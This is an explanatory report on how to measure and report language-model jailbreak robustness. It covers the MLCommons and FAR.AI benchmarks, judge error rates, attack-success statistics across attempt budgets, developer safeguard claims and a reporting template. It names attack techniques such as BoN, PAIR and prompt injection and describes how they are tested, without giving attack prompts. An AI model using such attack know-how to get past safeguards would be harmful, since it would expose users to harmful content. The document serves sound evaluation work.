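MLCommons, an industry consortium, has come closer to a fixed test. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a system under normal conditions and again under known jailbreaks, then reports the difference, called the Resilience Gap. MLCommons withholds the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

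In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) followed with version 0.7, which provides a classification of attacks and a testing method rather than a new set of results. It assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how the attack works. It also recommends checking the judge separately for each attack family, because a judge that is accurate overall can still be inaccurate on some families. Version 1.0, the latest, publishes rates by type of harm.

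A report of the Resilience Gap should include both underlying rates. Suppose one model's rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 12% under attack, and another's rises from 40% to 45%. The second model has the smaller gap, but it gives harmful answers almost four times as often under attack.

Government guidance covers the evaluation process more than the jailbreak setup. NIST AI 800-2, a draft released for public comment in January 2026, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An international network of government AI institutes published guidance on automated evaluation in July 2026, but that guidance excludes adversarial testing of safeguards (NAAIMES, 2026).

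| Effort | Fixes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security Cube, Xu and colleagues | Framework and metrics for attacks, defenses and judges | Comparison with other frameworks |
| TeleAI-Safety, Chen and colleagues | Requests and software | The user's choice of attack, defense and evaluation method |
| Prompt-security review, Hong and colleagues | A rule for when results are comparable | Which setup everyone should use |
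| Jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons | Harm categories, grading and a baseline for each system | Multi-turn attacks |
| AI 800-2 draft, NIST | Steps of an evaluation | The jailbreak setup itself |
| AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues | Requests, attack pool, judge and pass mark | Attacks that adapt to the target's answers |

### How judge errors move a pass mark

The FAR.AI leaderboard shows that even a well-documented standard can have problems. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. They ran these combinations on up to 360 requests across five areas of serious misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

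The judge consists of three evaluators running on the same language model, and a response counts as a success only if it passes all three. This keeps false positives rare but increases misses. On 600 human-labeled responses, the judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

If those error rates held for every combination, a combination that worked on every request would score only 76.4% on average, and one that worked on 90% would score about 69% and fail to qualify. Applying the formula for judge errors to a reported 75% gives a true rate of (0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 98%. Finding combinations with a true rate of 75% would require a reported cutoff of about 58%.

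The problem would be worse for biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes. A combination that always worked would average 67%, below the 75% threshold. Some combinations did pass in biology against an older model, so the judge may miss fewer successes from the strongest attacks. Still, "no universal jailbreak" probably rules out less than the threshold implies.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. They have little evidence that this holds for the most robust models, because the judge's miss rate can be estimated only from real successes, and only two of the four models in the human-labeled sample had produced many successes in preliminary tests.

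A result of zero also doesn't rule out jailbreaks outside the sample. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the random pool of 1,000, but the 95% Wilson interval for zero out of 1,000 extends to 0.38%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations. If the sample represents them well, several hundred thousand could work, though the result is no evidence that any do.

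### The case against one standard

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch them, so they rewrote the techniques in new forms. A benchmark that kept the original prompts would increasingly measure whether developers had already seen those prompts.

Developers can also tune a model to the requests, just as the R2D2 defense was tuned to one attack and its fixed phrases. But Xu and colleagues checked in two ways whether newer models did better on HarmBench because they had seen it in training, and concluded that this could not be the only reason.

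The usual remedy is to keep requests hidden and replace them regularly. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program NIST has started that tests models on unseen data, initially models that handle images and text. But the provider of a hosted model receives hidden jailbreak requests during the first test, so reusing them is risky. Outsiders also can't check whether the requests are harmful, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests in a public set weren't. Publishing each set after retiring it would allow such checks, but with a delay.

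When a benchmark has a new version, a change in attack success rate may come from the test rather than the model. Testers can check for this by running both versions on some of the same models. If a model has an attack success rate of 20% on the old version and 32% on the new one in the same week, the rise comes from the benchmark or from chance. A new model with a rate of 28% on the new version is then not worse than the first model, which had 32% on that version.

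The objection to a shared judge is more serious, because using the same judge everywhere could make wrong results look more reliable. Suppose 50 studies test attacks with a true success rate of 40%, and all use a judge with the leaderboard's average error rates. Each study would report about 32%, apart from sampling error. Their estimated *τ* would be close to zero, and the pooled rate would have a narrow confidence interval centered about eight points too low.

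Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are wrong on the same responses, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Language models do share blind spots, as *Jev-as-a-Reward* showed in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A standard should therefore publish each judge's rate separately and keep a human-labeled sample, instead of relying on a vote.

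Different organizations also need different tests. A hospital chatbot and a coding tool receive different harmful requests and let users do different things. NIST's August 2026 draft of another framework, AI 200-2, gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Organizations can still share a common standard if each runs a small shared test for comparison and adds its own tests for the risks it actually faces.

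On balance, the objections favor a versioned standard with replaceable parts over no standard at all. Without one, the same problems remain, but they differ from paper to paper and go undocumented.

### How developers state robustness

Developers have usually described safeguards in their own terms and compared a model with its predecessor, as FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). That can show improvement, but not how one company's model compares with another's.

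Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every test case had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some cases were much harder than others. These attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its task. The rates therefore don't measure how often the model complies with the harmful requests used in jailbreak benchmarks.

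In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only that technique, and its meaning depends on what counts as a case. If a case is a single attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts could have up to a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. If a case is a request with all its retries, the figure already accounts for repeated attempts.

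Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) describes a search that found no critical-severity jailbreak. Such a result depends on how severity is defined and how hard the testers searched.

| Statement | Metric | What a reader needs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate at three budgets | Judge errors, number of test cases, interval |
| Claude Fable 5 | Share of cases in which a classifier blocks one technique | Meaning of "case", attempts, rates for other techniques |
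| Claude Fable 5.1 | No jailbreak above a severity level | Severity scale, testers' time and access, attacks tried |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Number of attack combinations above a pass mark | Results for adaptive attacks, rates below the pass mark |

The three statements about Claude models concern different questions, so comparing them wouldn't show whether robustness improved between November 2025 and September 2026, even with perfect judges and huge samples.

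The target's name can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. So a jailbreak rate for one should not be applied to the other.

Cisco (2026), which runs its own security leaderboard, proposes that developers publish success rates by attack family with every model release. This would make it harder for developers to highlight only the attacks that their model resists. They would still need to use the same attack families, budgets and judges before readers could compare companies.

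### A reporting template

A robustness claim should fit on one page and include the following.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact version, access route, system prompt, filters, temperature, reasoning level and output limit |
| Attacks | Names, software versions, configurations, helper models and how the testers chose them |
| Requests | Source, version, number, category weights, and whether the developer could have seen them |
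| Budget | What counts as an attempt, and the rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Baseline | Rate for unmodified requests with the same budgets |
| Criterion and judge | Definition of success, judge version, instructions and cutoff |
| Judge errors | Human-labeled sample, with misses and false positives for this attack and target |
| Result | Raw and corrected rates with 95% intervals, by attack and category |
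| Date and exclusions | Test dates, and the attacks, languages and uses that the test left out |

If a company can't publish the attack prompts or requests for safety reasons, it can give them to an independent tester and publish the rest. The number of requests, the budget and the judge's error rates don't help an attacker.

### "ASR below 5%", rewritten

Suppose a developer advertises an "ASR below 5%" for its model. The following hypothetical results could be the basis for that claim. The test used 400 requests, and two people labeled the first response to each. For larger budgets, they checked only the responses the judge had flagged, so the confirmed rates are minimum estimates.

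| Attempts per request | Judge's rate | Confirmed rate | 95% interval for the confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 5.9% to 11.4% |
| 100 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 12.3% to 19.4% |

The advertised claim is true for one attempt, by either rate, but false for 10 and 100 attempts. A full statement could read:

> From October 19 to 23, 2026, the developer tested Model X 2.1 through its public API with the default system prompt, filters and settings. It chose two attacks, BoN and PAIR, before the test and ran them on 400 unpublished English requests, 80 in each of five categories. Every response counted as an attempt. BoN produced specific, usable harmful content for 3.5% of requests with one attempt (95% interval 2.1% to 5.8%) and for at least 15.5% within 100 attempts (12.3% to 19.4%). The 100-attempt rate was highest for cyber requests, at 22 of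 80. PAIR succeeded on at least 9% of requests within 100 attempts, and repeating the plain requests 100 times succeeded on at least 1.5%. On first responses to BoN, the judge marked 10 of the 14 real successes and 2 of the 386 failures as successes. The test did not include other attacks, other languages or tool use.

This is much longer than "ASR below 5%", but most of the added details could change a reader's conclusion. A complete report would also give the judge's name and instructions, the helper model for PAIR, and the remaining category rates.

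### What a buyer or regulator can conclude

A buyer can conclude that someone with BoN and 100 attempts per request could have gotten harmful content from this version for roughly one in six requests, perhaps more. If the product blocks users after a few attempts, the rates for fewer attempts are more relevant. The buyer can also compare Model X with a competitor that went through the same version of the test, especially if both faced the same requests and the testers measured the judge's errors on each model.

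A regulator with a limit of 5% at one attempt could not conclude that Model X meets it, because the interval reaches 5.8%. Nor does the test show that the model exceeds the limit. For an observed rate *p̂* below the limit *p*<sub>0</sub>, the number of requests needed to bring the top of the 95% Wilson interval down to the limit is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_0-\hat p)^2}$$

With a limit of 5%, this gives about 460 requests if the observed rate is 3% and about 1,800 if it is 4%. Uncertainty about the judge would raise both numbers. A rule that sets a limit but no sample size or attempt budget therefore leaves the company being tested to make those choices, which are the hardest part of designing the test.

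Neither reader can estimate how many harmful answers the model will give to the public. That would require knowing how many people make harmful requests, which requests they make and how persistent they are. The results also don't cover the next version of the model, a configuration with fewer safeguards or an attack invented after October 23.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems, but describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". This is the right way to use a test of known attacks, because a buyer can reject a product with a high, well-checked failure rate, which is good evidence that its safeguard is weak. A low rate shows only that the safeguard resisted those attacks at that budget, so a buyer with more at stake should also pay for testers who can adapt their attacks to the product.
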